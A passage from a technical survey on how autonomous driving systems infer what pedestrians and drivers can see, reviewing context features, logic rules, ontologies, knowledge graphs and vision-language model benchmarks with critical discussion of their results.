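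The invented numbers from the discussion of hidden context can also show how detection errors affect the number of conflicts. Of 1,000 pedestrians, 100 wear hoods and have a 10 percent risk of conflict, the rest have a 1 percent risk, and the car slows down when the risk exceeds 5 percent. Suppose the car's hood detector finds 80 of the 100 hoods and wrongly reports a hood on 5 percent of the other 900 people, or 45. The risk among the 125 people it flags is (8 + 0.45)/125, or 6.8 percent, so the car slows down for all of them. As before, slowing down cuts the risk for hooded people to 1 percent and makes no difference for the others. The 80 hooded people the car detects account for 0.8 conflicts, the 20 it misses for 2 and the other 900 people for 9. The total is about 12 conflicts, compared with 10 with a perfect detector and 19 without a detector.

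If the false reports rise to 15 percent, the detector flags 80 hooded people and 135 others. The risk in this group is (8 + 1.35)/215, or 4.3 percent. That is below the threshold, so the car no longer slows down for anyone. All 19 conflicts return, even though the detector still finds most of the hoods. A lower threshold would help, but the car would brake unnecessarily more often.

The sight-line calculation also degrades without information about which way the man is facing. A 200-degree field of view then contains the car with a probability of 200/360, or 0.56, and a field narrowed to 120 degrees by a hood contains it with a probability of 0.33. These probabilities are the same whether he is staring at the car or has his back to it. Body pose has a similar weakness, and Azarmi and colleagues attribute its low score partly to poor estimates of joint positions when people are distant or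 partly hidden.

Developers should train the prediction model on features estimated by the same software that the car will use. The model can then learn how far to rely on each feature, especially if it also receives a measure of the software's confidence. If it is trained on perfect annotations, it learns to treat every feature as fully reliable.

### Gains that vanish on another dataset

Vinkestijn and You also trained models on PIE and tested them on JAAD. One of these, TrEP, predicts crossings from the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed. For predictions three seconds ahead, its AUC fell from 0.87 on PIE to 0.44 on JAAD, slightly worse than guessing. At four seconds, it fell from 0.83 to 0.47. The vision-language model with the seven cues did worse than TrEP on PIE, but its performance dropped less on JAAD, where its AUC was 0.57 at three seconds and 0.63 at four.

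Cues such as traffic lights and waiting at the kerb may carry over between cities while patterns of boxes and speeds do not, but JAAD had only 59 test cases at four seconds, too few to distinguish 0.63 from chance with any confidence. JAAD also has no recorded speeds, so the researchers estimated them from the video. They think this is unlikely to have caused the drop, because TrEP did equally well on PIE with estimated speeds.

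Even a modest drop would be a problem for using these models on the road. PIE comes from one city, and *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) notes that all of it was recorded in clear weather. People seldom put their hoods up on a clear day, so we can learn very little about hoods from an ablation on PIE, however large the dataset is.

### Features that nobody listed

A model can use an explicit feature only if someone has thought to name it. JAAD's annotators recorded some of what pedestrians wore and carried, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that PIE has no labels for appearance. Anyone who builds features from PIE's annotations would have to add a label for the hood.

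More recent lists also leave out what another person can see. *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and proposes that a car should keep a continuously updated record of its context, with six groups of variables. The examples include weather, right-of-way rules, the predicted paths of pedestrians and the gaze of the car's own driver, but not what a pedestrian or another driver can see. The list is only illustrative, but the omission shows how easily even people who study context leave such knowledge unstated.

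Some features that people think of turn out to be of little use. *A low complexity contextual stacked ensemble-learning approach for pedestrian intent prediction* (2024) found that several of JAAD's behaviour labels show no distinct pattern for people who cross and people who don't. A clue that an expert thinks matters is worth testing, and the result may depend on what other information the model has.

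Developers can partly make up for an incomplete list of features by also giving the model the image. If "umbrella" is not on the list, a model that receives only the features will treat a man behind an umbrella like any other pedestrian, but it could learn the difference if it also received the image. On PIE, Vinkestijn and You got their best results by combining the vision-language model with TrEP. For predictions three seconds ahead, the AUC was 0.89 for the combination, 0.87 for TrEP and 0.83 for the vision-language model alone. But on JAAD, four seconds ahead, the combination scored 0.56 and the vision-language model alone scored 0.63. Given this result and the small number of test cases, it is unclear whether the combination would help in a new city.

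## Writing world knowledge down as rules, ontologies and graphs

A context feature is a single input, and a model still has to learn from examples how to use it. With knowledge representation, engineers also write facts and rules in a form a computer can reason with. The computer can then infer from "his hood is up" that the car should take care, without first seeing many examples of hooded pedestrians. But someone has to write the rules and keep them correct.

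### From a detection to a change of plan

A rule for the man at the kerb could look like this:

Pedestrian(p) ∧ AtKerb(p) ∧ HoodUp(p) ∧ FacesAway(p, c) → MayBeUnaware(p, c)

The symbol ∧ means "and". If p is a pedestrian at the kerb with his hood up, facing away from car c, then p may be unaware of c. A second rule connects this to driving:

MayBeUnaware(p, c) → HighRisk(p, c)

Suppose the car's camera network detects a person and gives him track number 12. A classifier detects a hood, and the software works out that he stands 0.4 m from the kerb with his back to the car. It stores these results as facts: Pedestrian(12), AtKerb(12), HoodUp(12), FacesAway(12, car). A program called a reasoner then looks for objects that meet all of a rule's conditions. It substitutes 12 for p, adds the fact MayBeUnaware(12, car), and from that derives HighRisk(12, car).

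Now suppose the man looked straight at the car two seconds ago and then turned round. The conclusion is wrong, but in classical logic no further fact can withdraw it. Everyday knowledge needs default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. Van der Ploeg, Braat and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave each default rule a priority and let the applicable rule with the highest priority decide. In their system, a car may not normally cross the dashed line to its left. It may do so if an object blocks the lane less than 20 m ahead, but not if an oncoming vehicle is within 50 m. The rule about the hood could take the same form:

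| Priority | Condition | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any pedestrian | Medium |
| 1 | At the kerb, hood up, facing away | High |
| 2 | Looked towards the car in the last five seconds | Medium |
| 3 | Something blocked his view when he looked | High |

The man's earlier look now lowers the risk to medium. If a van was passing between him and the car when he looked, the risk goes back up to high. The list still fails if he stands behind a railing, because the car will treat him as a high risk even though he cannot step out. An engineer can add a rule about railings, but then has to account for gaps in them.

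In van der Ploeg and colleagues' system, the risk level does not choose a manoeuvre. It sets the size of a "risk field" around the object, which adds a cost to every nearby position:

U = A exp(−½[(a/σ_a)² + (b/σ_b)²])

Here a and b are the distances from the object along and across the direction it faces. For a pedestrian, A is 3 at medium risk and 4 at high risk, and the field is also wider at high risk. For a man half a metre wide, the penalty at a position 3 m to his side is 1.3 at medium risk and 2.3 at high risk. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total penalty, which also includes the effort of steering and braking and the distance left to the goal. A stronger field makes the car keep further away or stop short. The field depends only on position, so it does not by itself make the car pass more slowly, which the experienced driver would do.

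The researchers ran 309 simulations with ten rules. In all 192 runs with a pedestrian crossing the road, the car stopped at least 2.5 m away and waited. In 108 runs with an obstacle and oncoming traffic, it hit a cardboard box once and failed to reach its destination twice. The simulator gave the software the position of every object, so the runs test the reasoning and planning but not whether a car could detect a hood.

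### Ontologies and the meaning of "hidden"

Rules written by different people work together only if they use words in the same sense. An ontology fixes those senses. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, built one for city traffic to help engineers find the circumstances that make it dangerous. They wrote it in description logic, a restricted form of logic in which a reasoner can always settle whether a conclusion follows. General definitions go into one part of the ontology and facts about a particular scene into another. A typical definition is

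OccludedPedestrian ≡ Is_Occlusion ⊓ ∃is_occluded.Pedestrian

which means "an occlusion in which the hidden thing is a pedestrian".

Description logic also treats a missing fact as unknown, not false. If the facts about a scene include no pedestrian, the reasoner does not conclude that there is none. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of a person in a carnival costume whom the car's detector fails to recognise.

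Description logic cannot calculate sight lines, so an ordinary program does it beforehand. The program draws a circle around the observer in a top-down view of the scene, with the visibility range as its radius. Each object casts a shadow from its outermost edges to the rim of the circle. A pedestrian's occlusion rate is the share of her outline that lies in shadow, and any rate above zero counts as an occlusion. If she covers 0.2 m² of ground and 0.15 m² of that is in shadow, the rate is 75 percent.

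This definition is exact, but it covers neither of the two scenes on our street. It assumes the observer can see in every direction, so it ignores whether the man is facing away or wearing a hood. It also omits the observer from the things that can cast a shadow, so a truck's own hood cannot hide the child from its driver. Engineers could add both cases using the angle and height calculations for context features. But a reasoner that uses the current definition will report no occlusion in either scene, and an engineer who assumes "occlusion" has its ordinary meaning may not notice the error.

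Westhofen and colleagues tested the ontology on drone recordings of four junctions in Aachen. In one recording, a car brakes hard for a pedestrian who appears from behind parked cars. The reasoner detected that the parked cars hid the pedestrian and the moving car from each other, but it did not report strong braking, because the car's deceleration was just below the threshold of 4.61 m/s². In three minutes of traffic, it detected 114,922 critical circumstances, or 628 per scene. Most were lane markings and other infrastructure hidden from view, so a car would still need a way to pick out the few that matter.

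The team also checked whether conflicts were more common when there was an occlusion. Cars and pedestrians had intersecting paths in 7 of 853 pairs with an occlusion and in 1 of 533 pairs without. The difference is in the expected direction, but eight cases are too few to establish a link.

### Keeping track of a cyclist behind a car

When a car ahead turns right and briefly hides a cyclist, a detector that handles each frame separately loses the cyclist until the cyclist reappears. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) addresses this by requiring an explanation for every disappearance.

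They used answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts, rules and constraints, and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy all of them. In each frame, the solver matches new detections to the objects it is already tracking. If an object has no matching detection, it may have left the view, the detector may have missed it, or it may have gone behind something. The last explanation has conditions, which in simplified form are

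possible(hides_behind(A, B)) if overlap(A, B), not hidden(A), not hidden(B).

The solver picks the combination of matches and explanations that fits the detections best, with a penalty for each track it starts or ends. Reasoning from an observation to its best explanation is called abduction.

In one example, a car disappears behind another in frame 179. The program keeps it as a hidden object and extrapolates its last movement, about 4.7 pixels to the right per frame. It predicts that the car will reappear 23 frames later, 107 pixels further along. If the predicted position is in front of the driverless car and the hidden car is due to reappear soon, another rule issues a warning, which the control software could use to slow the vehicle down.

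On KITTI, a standard collection of driving videos, this raised a tracking score based on misses, false detections and mixed-up identities from 45.7 to 50.5 percent for cars and from 28.7 to 32.6 percent for pedestrians. The tracker confused one pedestrian with another 115 times, down from 539. But false detections of pedestrians rose from 1,261 to 1,899, probably because the program sometimes kept tracking people who had gone or put them in the wrong place.

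The solver is slow when many objects overlap. On the researchers' computer, it processed about 32 frames per second with 10 overlapping objects and two per second with 50, and it took four seconds per frame with 100. Faster hardware helps, but processing time grows much more steeply than the number of objects.

The method also fails if the car arrives after the small child has walked behind the truck, because the car has no earlier track of her to keep. A programmer could add a rule that any hidden patch of ground may contain a child, but the car would then have to slow down for nearly every parked vehicle.

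### Rules that hold to a degree

All the rules so far treat a condition as either met or not met, but a hood detector outputs a probability. Probabilistic soft logic gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. *Plants Don't Walk on the Street* (Adilova, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) uses it to correct a network that assigns each pixel of an image to a class. One of its rules is that an object on a pavement and close to a traffic light is probably a pedestrian.

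The truth value of "A and B" is max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the values of A and B. Suppose that HoodUp has the value 0.9, FacesAway 0.8 and AtKerb 1. The three conditions of the hood rule together then have the value 0.9 + 0.8 + 1 − 2, or 0.7. The rule is fully satisfied if its conclusion, "he may be unaware", has a value u of at least 0.7. Any shortfall costs the square of the shortfall times the rule's weight. A second rule, that people usually notice cars, pulls u towards 0. If the hood rule has weight 3 and the second rule has weight 1, the program minimises

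3(0.7 − u)² + u²

and arrives at u = 0.525.

Truth values are not probabilities, and combining them can discard several weak clues that matter together. If all three conditions had the value 0.6, their combined value would be 0 and the rule would have no effect. If each condition instead had an independent probability of 0.6, the probability that all three hold would be about 0.22, which may be enough to justify covering the brake.

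Weights are useful because a program can learn them from labelled data, which also tests the rules. Adilova and colleagues wrote a plausible rule that an object near a traffic sign is more likely to be a pedestrian. Training gave it a weight of around 0.00001, which in effect deleted it. Learning a weight for the hood rule would require labels for who had noticed the car, which most driving datasets don't have.

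The researchers tested the method by adding artificial glare, fog, frost and snow to the images. The rules' ability to classify pedestrians hardly changed. However, the rules received the outline of every object from human annotations, which stayed perfect in all these conditions. The experiment therefore shows that rules can help once something else has found the objects, but finding them is much of the difficulty in fog. The Lamarr Institute's *Plants don't walk on the street*, the research group's own summary, acknowledges that in practice information about the objects would come from less reliable sources, and that more specific rules would take several rounds of work with human experts.

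### Turning a graph into numbers

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, made up of two things and a named relation between them. ConceptNet, a large public graph of common knowledge, contains triples such as (reptile, IsA, animal), each with a confidence score (*Integrating Knowledge and Reasoning in Image Understanding*, 2019). Researchers from Bosch and two American universities built a knowledge graph from the nuScenes labels. It has 5.95 million triples about 2.11 million things, but only 11 kinds of relation (Oltramari, Francis and colleagues, *Neuro-symbolic Architectures for Context Understanding*, 2020).

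To make the graph usable by a neural network, the researchers converted it into an embedding, which represents each thing and each relation by a list of numbers. In the simplest method, TransE, training adjusts the lists until, for every triple (h, r, t),

h + r ≈ t.

If each list has only two numbers, a certain car might be (1, 2) and the relation "takes part in" might be (3, −1). Their sum is (4, 1), so the event "parked car" should lie close to that point. Things with similar relations end up near each other, and a program can compare whole scenes by comparing their lists.

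When the researchers searched for the most similar pair of moments from different drives, they found a row of barriers in one and a row of stopped cars in the other. The two look different but present a driver with a similar layout. This kind of search could help developers find recordings of situations similar to one that worries them. The trial was an early one, and the researchers did not test whether the embedding improved driving.

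Converting labels into a graph doesn't add information missing from the labels, such as whether a pedestrian has his hood up or what a truck driver can see. Someone would have to add the missing relations.

### Inferring a pedestrian from the traffic around her

*Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* (Melo, Martín and colleagues, 2024) does add such relations. Its dataset, OccluRoads, has 99 clips of 9 to 40 seconds. Of these, 40 were filmed in Spain and 59 were made in the CARLA simulator, where people in virtual-reality equipment controlled the pedestrians. In 70 clips, other objects partly or fully hide a pedestrian for a time.

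For each clip, annotators recorded whether there was a zebra crossing, how many lanes the road had and whether vegetation lined it. For each frame, the labels give every vehicle's position, distance, brake lights and state of motion, such as "decelerating". A standard detector, YOLOv8, searched each frame for pedestrians. If it found none but a human checker knew someone was there, the frame was labelled as containing an occluded pedestrian. A pedestrian the detector missed for another reason, such as poor light, would get the same label.

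The researchers turned the labels into a knowledge graph and trained an embedding on it. To predict whether a scene will contain a hidden pedestrian 30 frames (1.2 seconds) later, their program applies Bayes' rule:

P(h|e) = P(h) P(e|h) / P(e)

The hypothesis h is that there is a hidden pedestrian. The evidence e might be a zebra crossing, vegetation, and a nearby car to the front left that is slowing down with its brake lights on. The embedding supplies each probability by scoring how plausible the corresponding triples are.

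The program reached an F1 score of 0.91, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.93. Melo and colleagues compared it with two networks that received only images, a convolutional network that scored 0.51 and a vision transformer that scored 0.49. The paper's "up to 42%" improvement is the 42-point difference between 0.91 and 0.49, which is a relative improvement of 86 percent.

Neither figure measures how much the graph itself helped, because the graph method also had better information. It used labels that people had written or checked and, in the simulated clips, the vehicles' true speeds. A fairer comparison would give the same labels to a simple classifier without a graph. The label for vehicle motion might account for much of the result, since vehicles were mostly braking in the scenes with hidden pedestrians and mostly kept moving in those without pedestrians. The test set also had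 only 17 clips. When the researchers trained the program on simulated clips and tested it on real ones, F1 was 0.80.

The evidence is well chosen, since a human driver who sees brake lights ahead also infers that the other driver has seen something. But the labels do not include traffic lights, so a car that brakes for a red light would look like evidence of a hidden pedestrian. The program may also count evidence twice. Suppose the chance of a hidden pedestrian is 20 percent, and brake lights are four times as likely if there is one. Seeing brake lights then raises the chance to 50 percent. If the program treats "decelerating" as a separate clue of equal strength, the chance rises to 80 percent, although both labels describe the same braking.

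### Getting the knowledge out of experts

All these methods rely on people to supply the facts and rules, which researchers building expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s found the hardest part. These programs reasoned with rules taken from interviews with specialists. MYCIN, for example, used several hundred rules to recommend treatment for blood infections. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, called acquiring knowledge its bottleneck. Experts had little time and left out what seemed obvious to them, and each new rule could conflict with older ones.

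Douglas Lenat thought that such programs failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write common sense down by hand, and over the following decades its staff entered millions of statements. Oltramari and colleagues criticise this approach as neither scalable nor comprehensive, because it depends heavily on the experts who encode the knowledge.

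Work on driving has the same problem on a smaller scale. Westhofen and colleagues wanted a rule for cyclists who ride across a pedestrian crossing, where German law gives them the right of way only if they dismount. They first had to agree on what counts as a cyclist, a crossing and riding over it, and the finished rule has 22 conditions. They started with a catalogue of about 300 dangerous circumstances and formalised 16. Some of the others may be hard to define exactly, and even "heavy rain" has no natural threshold, so they set one at 10 mm per hour.

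This history is a weaker objection to writing down only selected parts of what drivers know. Kambhampati's case for telling machines what people already know is strongest for knowledge, such as the geometry of a truck's blind zone, that is stable and has few exceptions. The hood rule is less suitable, as the railing example showed.

### Language models as rule writers

Language models may ease the bottleneck, because they are trained on a great deal of what people have written about traffic. They can draft a rule and a list of exceptions in seconds, and would probably include the railing. They could also translate an expert's ordinary sentences into logic, which used to take a specialist.

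There is still little evidence from driving. In their September 2026 review, Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 system in which a language model turns descriptions such as "school zone" or "aggressive driver behind" into adjustments such as a longer following distance. They say the system behaves in line with social norms but give no figure for the improvement. They list two open problems, which are how to check such norms and the delay while a language model computes its answer. Drafting rules in advance would avoid the delay, since the car would run only the finished rules.

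Checking the rules is harder, because a drafted rule can look sensible and still be wrong, like the one about traffic signs that Adilova and colleagues' training discarded. Developers could have a language model propose thousands of rules and then use recorded data to set their weights. That would work for common situations, but there are too few recordings of rare ones, where written knowledge is most needed. An expert would still have to judge those rules, though correcting a draft is usually easier than starting from nothing.

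An experiment could measure how much this helps. One group of experienced drivers would write rules for pedestrians at the kerb, a language model would write another set, and a second group of drivers would correct the model's draft. Researchers would then count how many surprises in new recordings each set covered, how often it slowed the car needlessly, and how many hours of expert time it took.

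Liu and colleagues observe that learned representations are replacing hand-tuned rules, such as fixed thresholds for how large a gap a car needs to change lanes. One method they review, CAPS (2025), sorts driving recordings into 64 groups without anyone naming them, and trains more often on the rare groups. In 220 simulated scenarios, this raised the driving score from 62.3 to 68.9 and the share of successful runs from 54.2 to 57.0 percent. The method doesn't require anyone to define a hood, but it is hard to tell whether any of the 64 groups has to do with hoods.

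Liu and colleagues do not expect learning to replace written knowledge entirely. They consider how to balance the two an open problem when a car combines sensor data with maps and other information. They find promise in a graph of the scene that the car keeps updating, with links for who is yielding to whom and what hides what. Such a graph could record that the truck hides the child from its driver, whether a written rule or a trained network supplied that fact.

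## Tests of what large image, text and video models have picked up

Developers train the largest vision-language models on much of the public internet, including driving manuals, accident reports and photographs of people in hoods. If these models have already learned what drivers know, nobody needs to write the rule about hoods. Most of them can explain why a hooded man might not see a car. It is harder to tell whether a model shown a picture works out what the people in it can see, and whether this affects what the model does next.

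### Two levels of perspective taking

Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective taking. Level 1 is judging whether somebody else can see a thing, and Level 2 is judging how it looks to them. Whether the truck's driver can see the small child is a Level 1 question. If the top of her head shows above the hood, whether he would recognise it as a child's is a Level 2 question. A common laboratory example of Level 2 is a 6 painted on the floor, which looks like a 9 to someone standing opposite.

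Prunty, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) that children master Level 1 before Level 2. Adults do Level 1 quickly by following the other person's line of sight. Level 2 takes them more effort, and they respond more slowly the further the other person's viewpoint is rotated from their own.

The researchers tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on 15,000 computer-generated pictures of a room seen from above, most of which showed a person and a letter or number on the floor. On the Level 1 question of whether the person could see the symbol, o4-mini was right at least 98 percent of the time when the person's viewpoint was close to the viewer's or nearly opposite, and 81 to 83 percent of the time at angles in between. o3 scored between 75 and 79 percent at every angle.

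In early trials the models struggled to tell which way the person was facing, so the researchers helped them by drawing an arrow along the line of sight. Finding that direction is much of the problem in the case of the man at the kerb.

The models did worse on Level 2. When they had to work out both how a symbol looked to the person and which side of the person it was on, o3's accuracy fell from 77 percent at angles under 45 degrees to 27 percent between 90 and 135 degrees. Prunty and colleagues suspect that models such as o3, which reason in writing before they answer, rely on simple tricks such as swapping left and right. Swapping works when two people face each other, but it fails when one faces at about a right angle to the other, as a pedestrian waiting to cross usually does to the direction of an approaching car.

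*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. The researchers showed 103 publicly available models a card with a few characters and a toy monkey on the far side, and asked what the monkey saw. Random guessing among the four options would be right 25 percent of the time, but the models averaged 9 percent. In 76 percent of their answers, they chose the characters as they appeared from the camera's position.

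The researchers tested 24 of these models further. On average, the models recognised in 90 percent of cases that the monkey's view differed from the camera's. They were right 26 percent of the time when they only had to rotate the characters, and 10 percent when they had to do so from the monkey's viewpoint. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have the component skills but cannot combine them. This is doubtful for the average model, since 26 percent is barely better than guessing. It fits the better models more closely. One rotated characters correctly 50 percent of the time but was right about what the monkey saw only 34 percent of the time.

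The answer key is also questionable. According to the paper, the card stands upright and the monkey faces its back. From there the monkey would see nothing, or a mirror image if the card were transparent. But the answers in the key are the characters rotated 180 degrees, so "pond" becomes "puod". The monkey would see that if the card lay flat between it and the camera. Wang and colleagues report no human scores, which would have shown whether people agree with the key.

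Where people look also affects what they notice. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), people asked which of two objects someone was looking at were right 94 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With four objects, people scored 76 percent and GPT-5.2 31 percent. *Eyes on VLM* (2026) found that general models are still far behind specialised ones at locating what a person is looking at, but much closer at judging social situations, such as whether two people are looking at each other.

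This weakness may matter little when a pedestrian is too far away for any camera to make out their eyes. At closer range, developers could run a specialised gaze network and give its output to the general model as a context feature.

### Questions that a photograph cannot answer

A driver also has to recognise when she cannot tell whether anyone is there. *VB* (Visibility Benchmark; Tripathi, 2026) tests whether models can judge what a photograph shows and decline to answer when it doesn't show enough. It has 100 sets of questions about photographs taken around New York University. A typical question is whether a laundry basket is visible. Each set includes a second photograph of the scene with one thing changed, and a second wording of the question that reverses the right answer. A model that relies on what such scenes usually contain will therefore get some of the questions wrong.

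Of the nine models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall scores, 0.728 and 0.727 out of 1. They were right on 83 and 80 percent of the questions they answered. GPT-5 was right on 85 percent, but it declined to answer 78 of the 300 scored questions. Most models handled a change in the wording better than a change in the photograph. When GPT-4o had answered the original question correctly, it was also right 89 percent of the time after the wording changed and 80 percent after the photograph changed.

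Some of the photographs don't contain enough information to answer the question, such as which of several mailboxes is the correct one. Tripathi left these out of the main scores and did not report results for them separately. All 300 scored questions have a definite answer, so the results show how often models wrongly decline to answer, but not how often they give an answer when the photograph contains too little information.

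The scoring also discourages caution. In its largest component, a right answer scores the confidence the model gave (between 0 and 1), a wrong answer scores 0, and declining to answer scores 0.25. A model that tossed a coin and always gave a confidence of 1 would average 0.5, so guessing scores better on average than declining. A self-driving car's model needs the opposite incentive. If it cannot determine whether a child is standing behind the truck, it should report that, and the car should slow down.

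Tripathi gives no human scores, although he defines the right answer as the one a careful person would give. Seven of the sets, with 21 questions in total, concern what one person knows about another's view, such as whether Bob knows that Alice cannot see a card. GPT-4o got 20 of these questions right, but 21 questions are too few to rank the models.

A single photograph also leaves out what people saw a moment earlier. *SpatialToM* (November 2026), a set of tests, includes tasks that require a model to track what someone can see as they move and turn. These tasks are closer to the case of the man who looked at the car and then turned his back.

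### Acting on what another person can see

A self-driving car has to act on its judgment of what others can see. Psychologists study how people do this with the Director Task. A participant and a "director" face each other across a set of objects, some of which are hidden from the director. If the director asks for the largest block and the largest one is hidden from him, he must mean the largest that he can see. In one version of the task, adults reached for the hidden object 24 percent of the time, and children of about six did so 52 percent of the time.

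In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine models twelve such scenes. The models were right 71.3 percent of the time when asked only which blocks the director could see, but 12.0 percent of the time when asked only which block to move, where they usually chose the hidden block. When asked first which blocks the director could see and then which block to move, they chose the right block 59.3 percent of the time.

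The averages mask large differences between models. The 12.0 percent represents 13 correct moves out of 108, 12 of them by Gemini 3.0 Pro. When the researchers first asked the models what the director could see, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 correct moves to 12, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0 to 10. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Seven of the models made almost no mistakes in a version where nothing was hidden from the director, so they could identify the blocks and follow the instruction.

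In October 2026, a group that included three of the same researchers published results that make it less certain that most of these models knew what the director could see but did not use it until someone reminded them. That would be the third of the gaps described at the start, in which a model has the knowledge but does not act on it.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, tested ten models, all but one newer, on 160 scenes and found the opposite effect. Six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often when first asked what the director could see. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, chose it 4 percent of the time without the question and 92 percent with it. The models still mostly described the director's view correctly. The question had no detectable effect on Grok 4.6.

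Guo and colleagues think the first question changes how a model reads the second. Once it has answered a question about the director's view, "Which number will you move?" can seem to be about the model's own view. Several results support this:

- Asking first how many blocks were on the table had little effect on the GPT models, so an extra question does not by itself cause the errors.
- Rewording the request as "Which number does the director want you to move?" reduced choices of the hidden block by 12 to 76 points in the six GPT models.
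- Qwen3.8-27B, whose written reasoning the researchers could read, chose the hidden block 334 times after the question. In 318 of those cases it had reasoned that the director could not see that block.

The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt stating that the director does not know about the blocks he cannot see and refers only to those he can. After that, under 1 percent of replies described the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block. The six GPT models chose the right block 53 to 96 percent of the time. In most of their errors, they chose the visible block with the highest number painted on it, as if "largest" referred to the number.

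It is not clear why the same question helped in one study and hurt in the other, since the scenes, the wording and the labels on the blocks all differed. Zhang and colleagues also measured moves without the question, so the increase to 59.3 percent is real. But it may have come from a change in how the models understood the request, which would make it weak evidence that they had knowledge they were not using.

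The strongest of the newer models handle this task well. GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even with the question that misled the others. Without that question, four of the other GPT models chose the right block at least 90 percent of the time. Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-6 family, did so only 36 percent of the time. A car needs answers in a fraction of a second, so its developers may have to use a small model, and small models still fail in this way.

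So some failures that look like missing knowledge come from the prompt. This partly helps car developers, who write the prompt and can test many versions before anyone drives. In Vinkestijn and You's tests, the model predicted who would cross considerably better when the prompt included an instruction to check the pedestrian's head. But if one extra question can raise a model's error rate from 4 to 92 percent, developers have to repeat the tests whenever they change the wording or the model.

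### Dangers that depend on the action

The truck becomes dangerous to the child if the driver pulls forward. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models connect a scene with an action in this way, using household scenes. In one, a candle and a lighter lie on a coffee table near a window with curtains. Lighting the candle on the table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could start a fire. Each of the 1,512 scenes comes with one safe and one unsafe instruction, so a model cannot get both right by judging the picture alone.

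The 13 models in the main comparison approved 88 percent of the safe instructions but rejected only 30 percent of the unsafe ones. They judged both instructions correctly in 24 percent of the scenes, about the rate expected from random guessing. The best, a large Qwen model, reached 39 percent, and GPT-5.2 reached 16 percent.

A better prompt might not solve this problem. Lu and colleagues had already told the models to describe the scene, state the relevant knowledge and predict the outcome before giving a verdict. In this written reasoning, they found that the models had mostly overlooked the detail that made the difference, such as the curtains. Further training on safe and unsafe verdicts considerably improved the two open models they tried it on. An image generator drew most of the scenes, but the results on 50 real photographs were similar.

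None of the scenes involve traffic, where training data contains far more examples of what goes wrong, but the same design would suit driving. Researchers could show a model the truck and the child, then ask separately whether the truck can safely stay where it is and whether it can safely pull forward.

### Passing a test without looking closely

A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture by relying on what such pictures usually contain. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, studied this with a widely used test that asks whether a certain object is in an image. Vision-language models convert an image into at least a few hundred pieces, called tokens. When the researchers deleted three-quarters of the tokens at random, the accuracy of two models fell by only about 3 percent.

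The researchers also blacked out the object that each question was about. Qwen3-VL-32B had answered "yes" to 96 percent of the questions about objects that were present, and it still answered "yes" to 90 percent when the object was a black shape. That fell to 74 percent when a black rectangle also hid the object's outline, and to 35 percent when the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, although the correct answer was then always "no".

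The black shapes are weak evidence that models fill in what they expect, because an outline can be enough to recognise a pedestrian or a baseball glove. The replaced objects are better evidence. But the models do use the image, since their accuracy dropped close to chance without it. They seem to rely on its general content more than on details such as whether a man has his hood up.

Expectations of this kind are useful in driving if the model's output distinguishes them from what is visible. An experienced driver who sees a ball roll out from behind a truck also thinks of a child, but she doesn't believe she has seen one. A model that reports an expected pedestrian as visible, or an unexpected one as absent, gives the planning software false information.

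Poor images make such errors more likely. For *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) took photographs of city streets and blurred, darkened or partly covered them. They tested older models, such as Qwen2-VL, which then mentioned objects that were not there, left out pedestrians and gave inconsistent answers about whether it was safe to proceed. The researchers counted an ambiguous answer about safety as a failure, although "I can't tell" may be the best answer when a picture is dark.

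Pairs like those of Tripathi and of Lu and colleagues are the best defence against shortcuts. When two nearly identical pictures or instructions have opposite answers, a model that ignores the difference must get one wrong.

### What video prediction can teach

Video contains information that photographs lack, such as whether the man turned his head before he stepped out. A model that learns by predicting the next frame can easily miss this, because its loss counts every pixel equally. If x_{t+1} is the real next frame and x̂_{t+1} the predicted one, the loss is

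|x_{t+1} − x̂_{t+1}|²,

added up over all pixels. A camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million of them. If the man's head covers 10 by 10 pixels, it makes up 0.005 percent of the picture, so a turn of his head affects the error much less than leaves moving in the wind.

Latent prediction tries to avoid this problem. A network s first compresses each frame into a shorter list of numbers, and the model predicts that list:

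|s(x_{t+1}) − ŝ_{t+1}|².

The compressed version can leave out the leaves, which nobody could predict anyway. But there is no guarantee that it keeps the head.

Ren, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VideoWorld 2*, show how much this separation can help. They collected about seven hours of video of people folding paper and building with toy blocks. One network compresses the changes in each clip into a few codes from a vocabulary of 1,000. A ready-made video generator supplies the appearance of the desk, the hands and the paper, so the codes don't need to include it. Another network learns which codes follow which.

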